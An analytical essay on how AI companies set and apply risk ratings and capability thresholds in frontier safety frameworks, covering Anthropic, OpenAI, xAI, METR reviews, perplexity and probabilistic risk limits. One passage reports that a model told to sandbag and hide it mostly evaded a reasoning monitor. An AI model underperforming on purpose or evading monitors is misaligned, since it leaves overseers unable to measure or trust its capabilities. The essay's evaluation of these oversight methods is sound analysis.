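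To see whether these four arguments add up to "very unlikely", suppose someone starts with even odds, each "unlikely" argument cuts the odds to a quarter, and each "somewhat unlikely" one halves them. If the arguments are independent, the odds fall to 1 to 64, a probability of about 1.5%. If they all rest on the same evidence, together they are no stronger than the strongest one, and the probability is still 20%. The wording is the same in both cases, so readers need to know how much the arguments overlap.

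Rough numbers also help show which disagreements matter most. Mowshowitz rejects the claim that Anthropic would be "somewhat likely" to prevent harm from unknown pervasive misalignment, because misalignment that had spread so widely unnoticed would already have got past the company's checks. This is a good objection, but it has a limited effect on the total risk. If Anthropic expects to prevent 60% of the harm and the true figure is 10%, the share that gets through rises from 40% to 90%, which slightly more than doubles the risk. But "very unlikely" could mean 5% or 0.05%, which changes the risk by a factor of 100.

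The total risk also includes misalignment that someone engineers on purpose, which Anthropic rates "low". A sum of risks can't be smaller than any one of them, so the total should be at least "low", as Mowshowitz points out. Yet Anthropic thought its arguments probably supported "very low" for the total. The two ratings are compatible if "low" includes "very low", as it did in the February summary, but then the rating for engineered misalignment is even less informative.

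### METR's reviews

Outside reviewers can check whether the evidence supports a rating, although this is harder when the rating uses an undefined word. METR (2026) reviewed an unredacted version of Anthropic's separate report on the sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4.6 and agreed that the risk was very low. METR and Anthropic may have had different probabilities in mind, but METR had at least examined the argument behind the rating.

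METR was much less satisfied with the February rating for automated research. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, the "very low" rating depended mainly on a survey of 16 Anthropic employees, because most of the company's autonomy tests had become too easy for the model. In May, METR (2026) added that Anthropic had counted one missing answer, about 6% of the sample, as negative. On the original report's evidence alone, METR would probably have disagreed with the rating, but later evidence indicated that the model could not carry out research and development in key fields.

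"Very low" may therefore have been right even though Anthropic had not adequately supported it. A single rating combines the size of a risk with the quality of the evidence, which can vary independently. The climate panel has separate scales for likelihood and for confidence in its findings. Anthropic could likewise have called the risk from automated research "very low, on limited evidence", and readers would have known most of what METR later found.

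METR also reviewed the August report's section on automated research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

### The case for words

There is no record of past AI catastrophes from which to calculate a frequency. On automated research, Anthropic says that the probabilities are "difficult to assess" and that it has no consensus on a specific likelihood. If it published a figure such as 0.3%, readers might think someone had measured it, and the figure would probably be repeated without its caveats. "Very low" at least doesn't look like a measurement. Words can also show the direction of a change when nobody knows its size, as "higher than for previous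 models" did in April.

Loosely worded rules also leave room for good judgement in cases where a precise rule would be wrong. Mowshowitz expects companies to act if a model is clearly dangerous but hasn't technically crossed a threshold, and to find a way around the rule if a model crosses one harmlessly. Mowshowitz still thinks companies should honour their thresholds even when a crossing seems not to count, because a company in a hurry to release a model will always be able to find a reason why it doesn't count.

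False precision is a good reason not to publish 0.3%, but a company could still publish a range, such as "very low (between one in 100,000 and one in 1,000 over the next year)". Nobody would mistake that for a measurement. The range needs no more data than the word alone, since anyone who chooses "very low" over "low" has already roughly judged where one ends and the other begins. If senior staff can't agree on a range, the company can publish the lowest and highest of their estimates.

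Ranges can also mislead, because people will multiply them and the result can look much more reliable than the guesses behind it. But readers can at least see how wide the result is and which guess contributes most to it. With "low", "likely" and "somewhat likely", they have to supply their own numbers before they can judge either.

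## Deciding whether a threshold has been crossed

Raising a risk rating from "very low" to "low" triggers no safeguards, but moving a model across a capability threshold does. The company therefore has to decide which side of the threshold a model is on. A company that places a dangerous model below the threshold may release it with too little protection, while one that places a safe model above the threshold delays its release or pays for unnecessary safeguards.

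If a threshold is well placed, misjudging a model that is close to it does little harm. The serious mistakes come from imprecise tests, which can lead a company to think that a model is just short of the threshold when it is far past it.

### What a test result is worth

Suppose a company thinks there is a 30% chance that its new model is past a threshold. Its test flags 80% of models that are past the threshold, but also 40% of models that are not. Of 1,000 models like this one, 300 would be past the threshold, and the test would flag 240 of them. It would also flag 280 of the other 700. A flag therefore raises the chance that the model is past the threshold from 30% to 46% (240 ÷ 520). Of the 480 models without a flag, 60 are past the threshold, so no flag lowers the chance to 12.5%.

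Whether this test should affect the decision depends on how the cost of the safeguards compares with the harm they would avoid. If the harm avoided is 20 times the cost, the safeguards are worth applying whenever the chance that the model is past the line is above 5% (1 ÷ 20). Both 46% and 12.5% are above 5%, so the company should apply the safeguards whatever the test shows.

The next table compares three policies, with the cost of the safeguards set at 1. It assumes that the safeguards prevent all the harm and that models below the threshold are harmless.

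| Harm if the model is past the line | Average cost of never applying safeguards | Always applying them | Applying them only after a flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.7 |
| 20 | 6 | 1 | 1.72 |

When the harm is 20 times the cost, a company that waits for a flag does worse than one that ignores the test, because the 6% of models that are past the line but missed by the test do so much harm. When the harm is only three times the cost, the break-even chance is 33%, which lies between 12.5% and 46%, and the test becomes worth having. So a mediocre test can help a company decide whether to take an expensive step such as halting development, but not whether to add a cheap extra filter.

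A better test could matter in both cases. For a clean result to bring the chance that a model has crossed the threshold below 5%, the test would have to catch about 93% of the models that have crossed it, with the same rate of false alarms.

### Tests that nearly every model passes

A test is saturated when nearly every new model gets a high score on it. Suppose a saturated test flags 99% of models that have crossed the threshold and 95% of those that haven't. A flag then raises the chance that a model has crossed it from 30% to only 31%. A clean result would lower that chance to about 8%, but only about four models in 100 would get one.

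OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has several examples. OpenAI retired two tests it had used to decide whether a model had reached High in cybersecurity, because recent models had saturated them. It also ran four tests of whether Astra could help novices with known biological threats, each with a score that would point towards High:

| Test | Score pointing to High | Astra | Astra, counting refusals as correct |
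|---|---|---|---|
| Solving problems in virology experiments | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Fixing errors in published laboratory protocols | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Multiple-choice questions on hands-on knowledge | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Fixing errors in unpublished protocols | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

OpenAI counts refusals as correct answers, since a model that declines to answer may still know the answer. The resulting scores are an upper bound on what Astra knows. On the multiple-choice test, Astra is well below the line on its own answers but well above it once OpenAI adds the refusals. By OpenAI's count, Astra was above the line on three of the four tests. But OpenAI thinks recent models may have saturated the multiple-choice test and the one on unpublished protocols. Astra was above the line on only one of the other two. OpenAI treated Astra as High in biology as a precaution and said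 further laboratory studies might change its conclusion.

A high score can also come from memory. On ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks, Astra scored 100% even at the lowest effort level OpenAI tried. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, then recalled a different one and used that. OpenAI built a second version of the benchmark from flaws that became public after Astra's training data ended.

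Low scores have a different weakness, because a model might do badly on purpose. Researchers call this sandbagging. When OpenAI told Astra to sandbag on a set of questions about dangerous knowledge, its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When OpenAI also told it to avoid detection, a monitor reading its reasoning detected less than 11% of the questions it sandbagged. The same monitor detected nearly all of those sandbagged by the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI concludes that it probably couldn't reliably catch a model that sandbagged in secret.

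Astra did this when instructed to, and OpenAI does not report that it underperformed unprompted. Still, the result makes a finding that a model is below a threshold less trustworthy than a finding that it is above one. This applies to OpenAI's conclusion that Astra is below the High threshold for AI self-improvement.

Outside evaluators face this difficulty too. Based on METR's evaluations of public models, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure.

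### The zone of ambiguity in biology

Anthropic ran into saturated tests in biology before Astra existed. By February 2026 its models passed most of the tests it could run quickly, so Anthropic could no longer make a strong case that the risk from a given model was low. But passing them wasn't strong evidence that the risk was high either. Anthropic calls the range between these two conclusions a "zone of ambiguity".

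Anthropic looked for better evidence by supporting a large wet-lab trial, in which people do practical laboratory work instead of answering questions. The results were also ambiguous. Such a trial takes so long that Anthropic has more powerful models by the time it ends.

The delay matters more when a trial finds that the model didn't help. If an older model clearly helped people in the laboratory, a more capable successor probably would too, so a slow trial can still show that the current model has crossed the threshold. But the successor might help even if the older model didn't. A slow trial therefore does little to show that a new model is below the threshold, which is what a company wants to establish when deciding whether it can do without safeguards.

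In May 2025, Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards for the models concerned as a precaution, before determining whether they had crossed the threshold. This was in line with its rules at the time, which favoured safeguards when the evidence was unclear. Since October 2024, Anthropic had required a positive case that a model was sufficiently far from a threshold, instead of relying on tests chosen in advance. The October 2024 revision also dropped a fixed sixfold safety margin between current models and the threshold, because nobody could predict well enough how large the margin should be.

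The worked example supports what Anthropic did. The ASL-3 safeguards protect against a catastrophe, and Anthropic later described their cost to the company as reasonable, so the break-even probability was probably low. Anthropic was going to apply the safeguards either way, so misjudging whether the model had crossed the threshold would have changed very little.

The ambiguity was a bigger problem for Anthropic's other plan, which was to cite a crossed threshold as evidence when urging governments and competitors to act. A company can sensibly spend its own money to guard against a 12.5% chance of danger, but it will struggle to persuade others to accept costly rules on that basis. Precaution also gets harder to justify as safeguards get more expensive, because "we can't rule it out" is a weaker reason to stop a business than to add a filter.

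### Three wordings of one threshold

Anthropic has had more trouble with automated research. In October 2024 it added a threshold for AI that could significantly advance AI development, and five months later it split it in two. In February 2026 it decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the lower threshold, for automating entry-level research work. But it admitted that this was "becoming increasingly difficult" to establish with confidence and required more subjective assessments than it would have liked.

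Crossing that threshold would have required Anthropic to explain how it had dealt with the risk of its models pursuing harmful goals of their own. Anthropic had already promised to publish a sabotage risk report for every future frontier model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5. It therefore did much of the required work without deciding whether the threshold had been crossed, as it had in biology.

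The February Risk Report depended mainly on the survey of 16 employees. METR objected to the survey's small sample, coarse answer options and framing of the questions. In its own earlier research, METR had found it hard to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys. The sample size alone is a serious limit, because even if one in six employees would have said that the model could do the work, a random sample of 16 would include none of them about 5% of the time. METR also thought the argument overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it.

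The third version of Anthropic's policy, published the same month, did cover that possibility. It set the line at AI that could compress two years of progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one year. Readers pointed out that "progress" could mean either overall progress in what AI can do or the productivity of researchers. In April, Anthropic specified in version 3.1 that it meant overall progress.

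These two meanings differ much more than they seem to. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but wrote in a personal capacity, relates them with a simple model in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). In the model, AI improves through more computing power and better algorithms. Researchers need computing power for experiments to find better algorithms, so the pace at which algorithms improve rises only with the square root of the researchers' labour. Four times the labour, for example, doubles the pace.

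Anthropic's own example of a normal year has computing power and algorithms each contributing a factor of three, for a ninefold gain. Applying Cotra's model to it gives:

| | Pace of improvement in algorithms | Gain in one year | Overall pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal year | 1 | 3 × 3 = 9 | 1 |
| Researchers twice as productive | 1.4 | 3 × 4.7 = 14 | 1.2 |
| Researchers nine times as productive | 3 | 3 × 27 = 81 | 2 |

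On one reading, Anthropic would reach the threshold when AI doubled its researchers' output, which would speed up progress by about a fifth. On the other, AI would have to make its researchers about nine times as productive. Cotra puts this multiple at four to nine when the acceleration starts, and suggests about ten after several months, because the easier discoveries run out faster.

Anthropic said it had always meant overall progress. It wrote on its update page that the change did not significantly affect the policy's substance, but in the policy's change log it acknowledged "some substantive changes" to this threshold, made to better reflect the original intent.

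In version 3.4, in July, Anthropic decided that the threshold would not be crossed if AI only made up for a slowdown in progress from other sources. Suppose progress from those sources fell to half its old pace, and AI tools then doubled that reduced pace. Research would be twice as fast as it would be without AI, but no faster than before. Anthropic wants to detect the start of a process in which AI improves AI faster and faster, and a steady overall pace gives some reason to expect the trend to continue instead of accelerating.

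That reason is coherent, and so is the reason for version 3.1. But each change settled an open question in a way that made the threshold harder to cross. A model that doubled researchers' output, or merely offset a slowdown, could have crossed the threshold under a looser reading but can't under the current one.

### METR's estimate and Anthropic's filing

Under the current wording, Anthropic can meet the threshold if it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to its research. Automation must also plausibly account for a substantial part of the increase.

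In the public version of its August Risk Report, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research significantly, though "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less certain in a private version, which METR read. The central estimate there was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but still found it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated that one indicator in the private report implied an acceleration by a factor of 1.97.

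A gap of 0.03 is far smaller than the uncertainty in any of these estimates. "About two, and we can't tell which side" would have been a more informative summary than "not yet". METR similarly found, in its November review of the report, that the July models might already have crossed the line.

METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewing about 15 employees and studying internal data, before publishing *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on November 5. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR would not have been surprised if the rate were closer to 1.3 or 3 times the earlier one.

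The main measurement used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. METR estimated that this score was rising 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from other developers, the estimate fell to 1.4.

These figures are too uncertain to show whether Anthropic's acceleration is above or below two. If the interval from 1.5 to 2.8 represents a spread of reasonable belief that is roughly bell-shaped on a logarithmic scale, there is about a 40% chance that the true figure is above two. The choice of baseline adds more doubt. METR compared recent progress with a period that ran to October 2025, while the baseline in Anthropic's policy is the fastest sustained rate before AI made a significant contribution. If AI was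 already speeding up research during METR's baseline period, the acceleration could be greater when measured against the policy's baseline.

The condition about automation is easier to meet. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, and was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration.

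Outsiders can't fully check these conclusions because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying the details could speed up other developers. The redacted evidence might not have settled the matter, since METR found that much of it had several plausible interpretations.

Cotra, who had not seen the redacted material, thought that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thought the doubling had obviously been happening. At the start of November, Anthropic said in its S-1, the document a company files with US regulators before selling shares to the public, that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In an amended S-1 on November 10, it said that it had met the threshold. Anthropic based this on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, rather than on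 observations of current models.

The words "or expect" in the policy allow this. They make sense for an early warning, which is of little use after the event, but they also make the classification depend on a forecast. The policy doesn't define how confident Anthropic must be or how soon the doubling must come, so two executives with the same data could disagree in good faith about whether the company "expects" it.

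Anthropic declared that the threshold had been crossed when the evidence would have let it keep denying this, which counts against the simple suspicion that companies will deny a crossing for as long as they can. But the declaration committed the company to fairly little. Crossing the threshold means more security research, fuller logging and an outside review of the Risk Report, but it can require a delay only in the two situations that depend on competitors. A company about to sell shares also has a reason to disclose a risk early, because investors may sue if it leaves one out.

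### OpenAI's month of doubt about Astra

OpenAI had to decide about Astra faster, under a policy with more immediate consequences. On the evening of August 6, 2026, after a few days of evaluations, it concluded that it could not rule out Critical ability in cybersecurity. It announced this the next day and began applying stricter controls without waiting for a firm answer.

OpenAI paused internal work with Astra that did not meet the new security requirements. It extended monitoring to everything Astra did as an agent, including during training and testing. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), the company would slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards.

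These measures are far more burdensome than a filter. OpenAI estimated on August 18 that monitoring needed about 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored. It also expects staff to pause the activity if they receive a top-priority alert and can't establish within 30 minutes that it is false. This is the same rule on a small scale, because staff are expected to choose caution when in doubt.

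A security incident, as well as the threshold, contributed to the slowdown. In July, agents in one of OpenAI's cyber evaluations had broken into Hugging Face's systems, which host AI models. Astra was not involved. OpenAI then paused some frontier training for two weeks, including some of Astra's, and delayed its largest planned run of reinforcement learning until August 28 while it tightened security. It would probably have done much of this even if Astra had clearly been below Critical.

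On September 1, OpenAI said it now believed Astra was at Critical. The saturated public benchmark contributed little to this conclusion, but harder tests still separated Astra from its predecessor. In one set of 22 challenges modelled on software like that in OpenAI's own systems, Astra broke into ten targets and GPT-5.6 Sol into one. Besides the browser escape, Astra combined several flaws in a hardened operating system to gain full control of it.

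Even this evidence wasn't conclusive. One way for a model to reach Critical is to find and exploit flaws in "many" well-protected critical systems, and OpenAI had to decide whether a browser, an operating system and a handful of other targets were enough. It chose the stricter label despite the doubt.

By then the label made little difference, because OpenAI had already applied the controls. It was also satisfied with Astra's safeguards, and it released the model two days later. The threshold had most of its effect during the 25 days when OpenAI didn't know whether Astra had crossed it. If OpenAI had treated the model as High until it had proof, its policy would not have required the extra safeguards during those weeks of training and testing.

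Treating the model as Critical also had drawbacks for its users. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that OpenAI warned the safeguards might slow or stop legitimate work, including tasks unrelated to cybersecurity. If Astra had actually been below the Critical threshold, a false alarm would have caused those interruptions.

### What a gate adds to an unclear boundary

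Risk matrices have unclear boundaries too. A British planner who thinks an event has a probability between 4% and 6% must choose between the 1–5% band and the 5–25% band, and no rule about matrices will make the estimate more precise. But the choice usually moves the event by only one cell among dozens, and the planner can compare it with events in nearby cells before deciding what to fund. A company deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold has only one model and one threshold to consider, and its answer can determine whether months of work go ahead.

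The size of that consequence gives the company a reason to read the evidence, or the definition, in its own favour. Matrices have this problem too, as the borderline grades in car safety show. But AI companies, which profit from the release, have more freedom than an engineer who fills in a standard matrix, because they write the definition, run most of the tests and decide what the results mean.

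The companies have a good reason to keep revising their definitions, because they wrote the first ones before anybody had seen the models they would apply to. Anthropic argues that tests fixed in advance can miss new risks or be stricter than the danger warrants, and its abandoned threshold for autonomous behaviour supports this. A company that kept a bad definition for consistency would apply safeguards in the wrong places.

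Critics accept that definitions need to improve, but worry about who changes them and when. Mowshowitz warned that a company in a hurry can always find a reason why a crossing doesn't count, and the history so far gives this worry some support. Anthropic has changed its research threshold twice, narrowing it both times as its models approached it. Rewording its threshold for new biological and chemical weapons may also have spared the company from extending its protections to more uses. But OpenAI chose the stricter label for Astra, and Anthropic eventually declared its research threshold met.

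Better tests would reduce the temptation. A much simpler step would also help: when Anthropic and OpenAI change a definition, they could report where their current models stand under both the old wording and the new one. For automated research in November 2026, the two wordings would have given very different results. According to Cotra, Anthropic's staff informally reported that internal models were speeding up their work about twelvefold. Even if they had overstated this by a factor of five, the speedup would have passed a threshold of doubled productivity, while METR's main estimate still put the chance of doubled progress near 50%.

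## Numerical limits: benchmark scores and probabilities of harm

Anthropic's research threshold already contained a number, a doubling of the pace of AI progress, but people still disagreed about what had to double. A numerical threshold is clear only if people know what the number measures. Two kinds of number could replace verbal thresholds in a frontier safety framework. A capability score measures what a model can do, such as the share of test questions it answers correctly. A risk threshold sets the maximum acceptable probability of a given harm, such as one chance in 10,000 a year of an attack that kills 1,000 people. Scores are fairly easy to obtain but hard to connect to harm. Risk thresholds specify the harm, but no test shows directly whether a model is within one.

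### Benchmark cut-offs at xAI and Magic

xAI, the developer of the Grok models, went further than most companies in writing numbers into its policy, and later took them out again. In February 2025, xAI's *Risk Management Framework* (2025), then a draft, included a table of benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) with columns for a threshold and a reference score. The final version in August dropped these thresholds, as Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, point out. By then xAI had released Grok 4, which exceeded the draft's thresholds on cyber tests.

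By December, xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025) had two other limits. Before release, a model had to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry, from a set xAI developed with the biosecurity organisation SecureBio. Its rate of dishonesty also had to be below 50% on MASK, a benchmark that compares a model's answers to neutral questions with its answers under pressure to lie. Strictly speaking, both limits measure a model's behaviour rather than its ability.

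Both limits are precise, but they are poor measures of harm. Suppose Grok answers 4% of the restricted questions, which is within the limit. An attacker who asks 50 of them gets about two answers, and how much this helps depends on which two. If each answer from a new version is ten times as useful, the attacker gets ten times as much help, yet the model passes with the same score. xAI also did not specify whether testers try to get around the refusals, and doing so could raise the rate a great deal.

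The honesty limit is less directly related to harm. A model that lied in 49% of cases would pass. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a post on the forum LessWrong about the August version, objects that MASK has almost nothing to do with catastrophic misalignment. That seems largely right, because a model could tell the truth in this test and still take dangerous actions when working as an agent. xAI acknowledged that a model may change its behaviour when it recognises a test.

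xAI's current policy, the *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026), has no numerical cut-offs. Since June 30, when it took effect, the release decision has reflected "an overall judgment based on all the available evidence". xAI says it reviews "risk tiers" for each danger, but it doesn't set them out. It also promises to estimate the probability and severity of each harm, which is closer to what matters than a score on MASK. But outsiders could have run MASK on Grok and compared the result with the old limit, and they can't check an overall judgment that way.

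Magic, which develops coding models, also relies heavily on benchmark scores, according to METR. But it describes dangerous capability levels in words and calls them illustrative. In biology, for instance, a model reaches the level if it lets a malicious non-expert make a viable pandemic agent. Magic promised to develop detailed tests of such abilities before deploying frontier coding models. A general score is useful for deciding when to start that work, because a mistake at that stage would only lead to some unnecessary or slightly late testing.

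### Perplexity as a measure of pace

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that all developers should use a single score, perplexity, to compare their models and to inform shared safety standards. Pachocki wants to attach common limits to this score. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called in September for companies to slow AI development together, but Cornelißen (2026) notes in *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* that nobody had settled how to measure its speed.

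Perplexity shows how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen in training. The model reads a passage and, at each point, gives a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). If p₁, p₂ and so on are the probabilities it gave to the tokens that actually came next, then

log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) ÷ n.

A model that gave the right token a probability of 0.8 in one position and 0.2 in the next would have an average score of about 0.92. Lower scores are better, and a perfect predictor would score 0.

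OpenAI tested its models on its own internal source code. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists the main figures. The last column below converts them into the typical probability (a geometric average) that the model gave to the right token, assuming that OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual:

| Model or range | Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the right token |
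|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% |
| Model that began producing groundbreaking mathematics | 0.76 | 47% |
| Range where OpenAI expects further transformative abilities | 0.68–0.70 | 50–51% |

Distances in log-perplexity have an exact meaning, but as a measure of danger the scale is ordinal at best. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 are 0.08 apart, and a further fall of 0.06 to 0.08 would take the mathematics model into the range where OpenAI expects transformative abilities. These distances don't measure added danger, so the second step could add as much as the first or a thousand times as much.

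A benchmark score can even fail to rank models by their dangerous capabilities. According to OpenAI, chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model works through a problem in writing before it answers, does not lower the model's perplexity. Two models could therefore have the same perplexity even if one is much better at planning a cyberattack because it reasons better.

A limit on perplexity might therefore change how companies improve their models without slowing the companies much. A company that reached the limit could turn to reinforcement learning and better reasoning, which perplexity largely doesn't measure. OpenAI's separate proposal for safety cases would cover frontier training runs of that kind.

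A company near the limit would also have an incentive to worsen its score deliberately. It might leave the kind of text used in the test out of training, so that the model predicted that text badly but lost little ability elsewhere. A shared limit would also need a test that every company could use. OpenAI's source code would work only if OpenAI let others use it, and scores are of little use for models that have trained on the test text.

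Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, welcomes perplexity as a good candidate for one measure among several, which is a more defensible role. Regulators already use the amount of computing power spent on training as a first filter for models that need closer study. The weakness of that filter, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), is that better algorithms can produce a dangerous model with less computing power than expected. Perplexity would reflect at least some of those improvements. Companies could use it to decide when to run their tests for dangerous abilities, but not to replace those tests.

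A single benchmark score cannot show how much harm a model will do, because it leaves out the attackers, the safeguards and the damage from each successful attack. Anyone applying a limit stated as a probability of harm has to take all of these into account.

### Limits stated as probabilities

Koessler and colleagues give an example of such a limit: the likelihood that cybercriminals use an AI system to cause a given amount of economic damage must not rise by more than a given number of percentage points. Other industries have long had similar limits. In American aviation, failures that would prevent a plane from continuing to fly and land safely should have a probability of at most one in a billion per flight-hour. For British nuclear plants, a risk of death to a member of the public above one in 10,000 per plant-year is unacceptable, and one below one in a million is broadly acceptable.

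Many industries use two limits like these. When a risk falls between them, the operator must keep reducing it until further reductions would cost grossly more than they are worth. Critics call this rule vague, but it gives regulators an option between allowing an activity outright and forbidding it, which a single pass/fail limit does not.

A limit must also specify which risks it covers. The American rules for rocket launches used to allow a risk of 30 in a million each from debris, toxic gas and blast. Regulators later replaced these limits with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three combined. A launch with a risk of 40 in a million from debris and almost none from the other two would have failed the old test but passes the new one. Capability thresholds have the same problem of scope when a policy checks each danger separately, but adding up tiers cannot fix it.

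A limit on the probability of harm also depends on the period it covers. Koessler and colleagues suggest that 12 months would fit the business year, but point out that an annual limit could miss a biological weapon that takes several years to develop. For dangers that exist without AI, they usually prefer an absolute limit on the added risk, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks would kill far more people than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks. If the baseline for measuring added risk included models that competitors are expected to release, each company could justify recklessness by pointing to the others.

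The main argument for risk thresholds is that they concern the harm itself. A company can use the same unit, such as expected deaths, for cyberattacks and biological weapons, which helps it avoid spending heavily on the smaller danger. Setting the limit in advance also makes it harder for the company to decide, after seeing the results, that whatever risk the model poses is acceptable. And the limit leaves the company free to choose its safeguards, so a rule written today wouldn't require methods that may soon be out of date.

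Companies accept some risk whether or not they write it down. In an example from Koessler and colleagues, a company that releases a model could be accepting a 0.01% increase in the risk that a malicious person acquires a biological weapon. Koessler and colleagues also think ignoring probability can make capability thresholds too strict, because attackers may not have access to the model or society may have improved its defences.

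The main objection is that nobody can yet estimate the risks reliably. Aviation regulators can estimate risks without testing a plane for a billion hours (about 114,000 years of continuous flying) because they have extensive data and understand how planes fail. AI companies have few past incidents to learn from, and although they know what their models can do, governments know more about potential attackers.

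Companies also have an incentive to produce low estimates if whether a model can go ahead depends on them. A company can choose favourable assumptions at every step, and the result will still look scientific. Koessler and colleagues suggest giving each step of an attack to a different assessor, including people from outside the company, and having regulators check the work.

Better estimates wouldn't settle how much risk is tolerable. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey in which the acceptable annual probability of an accident that kills 1,000 people ranges from one in a million to one in 100 billion, depending on the industry and country. These limits differ by a factor of 100,000, even though regulators already understand the activities well. AI may bring much larger benefits than these activities, but it may also do much more harm. Koessler and colleagues conclude that regulators are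 ultimately the most legitimate bodies to set the limit.

### From a risk threshold to a capability threshold

Koessler and colleagues advise setting capability thresholds with the help of risk thresholds. A company would first choose a limit on harm. It would then build a risk model, which traces the steps from an AI model's abilities to the harm, and work backwards to the level of ability at which the risk would exceed the limit.

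Suppose the limit is 0.0001 expected extra successful attacks a year. The company thinks 50 groups will try each year, and its safeguards let through 10% of the uplift. The highest tolerable uplift per attempt is then

0.0001 ÷ (50 × 0.1) = 0.00002, or one in 50,000.

No trial could detect so small an effect, since even with 50,000 attempts in each arm of the trial, the company would expect only one extra success. It would have to infer the uplift from easier tests and expert judgement. If the number of groups could be anywhere from five to 500, the tolerable uplift could range from one in 5,000 to one in 500,000.

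The calculation is useful despite this hundredfold range, because it shows which assumption matters most. A company that writes "significant uplift" is just as uncertain about the number of attackers, but readers can't see that from the wording. The calculation would also have exposed the oddity in OpenAI's two frameworks, where the definition of severe harm became at least 20 times broader while the capability thresholds hardly changed.

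The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, likewise calls capability thresholds an "effective compromise" while risk estimates remain poor, but warns that on their own they can miss how people will use a model. Koessler and colleagues want risk limits to inform the choice of threshold without dictating it. A company might keep a threshold that seems too high by its own risk estimate if it had good reason to distrust the estimate or thought the benefits were large enough. This is sensible, but it gives the company back some of the discretion that a limit set in advance was supposed to remove.

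### How far companies state a limit

Stelling and colleagues, at the nonprofit SaferAI, checked how much of this the companies had put in writing. They graded 12 frameworks against 65 weighted criteria taken from established risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. One researcher scored most of the criteria, another scored those on governance, and two more reviewed all the scores. The median overall score was 18%, and the highest was Anthropic's, at 34%.

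Scores were even lower for risk tolerance, the maximum risk a company will accept. Three companies did better than the rest, all of which scored below 10%:

| Company | Overall score | Score for risk tolerance | What the framework states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | 21% | 22% | Catastrophic outcomes to prevent in each area |
| OpenAI | 33% | 16% | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage |
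| xAI | 16% | 13% | More than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage from certain attacks |

All three describe a severity but give no acceptable probability. None of the 12 companies expressed its tolerance as a combination of severity and probability, or documented how it would choose a limit. Eight of them scored 10% or less for giving numbers in their capability thresholds. OpenAI scored higher because its Critical threshold for AI self-improvement is partly numerical.

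The grades treat ordinal categories as quantities, a weakness that critics also see in risk matrices. Each criterion gets one of seven marks, and the weighted averages count "moderately addressed" (50%) as worth twice "partially addressed" (25%). The difference between Meta's 22% and OpenAI's 16% therefore means little. The finding that no company stated an acceptable probability doesn't depend on the averaging.

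SaferAI isn't entirely detached, either, as it discloses that it helped G42, one of the companies it graded, write its framework. The study also covers only what the frameworks promise, so a company would get no credit for a strict internal limit.

Some frameworks have changed since SaferAI assessed them. Anthropic has released a third version of its policy, and OpenAI and xAI now say they estimate the probability as well as the severity of harm. None of the three has published a maximum probability of harm that it would accept. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) ranks OpenAI first for risk assessment because of its broader set of evaluations and its work with varied outside testers, but a company can improve both without saying how much risk it would accept.

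### The demand for published estimates

Collman, Rogero and Brewer want companies to state their numbers openly. All three work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that warns about the dangers of superintelligent AI, but they speak for themselves in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*. They reviewed five frameworks from March 2025 or earlier and found that none stated an acceptable level of residual risk or explained how the company would assign probabilities.

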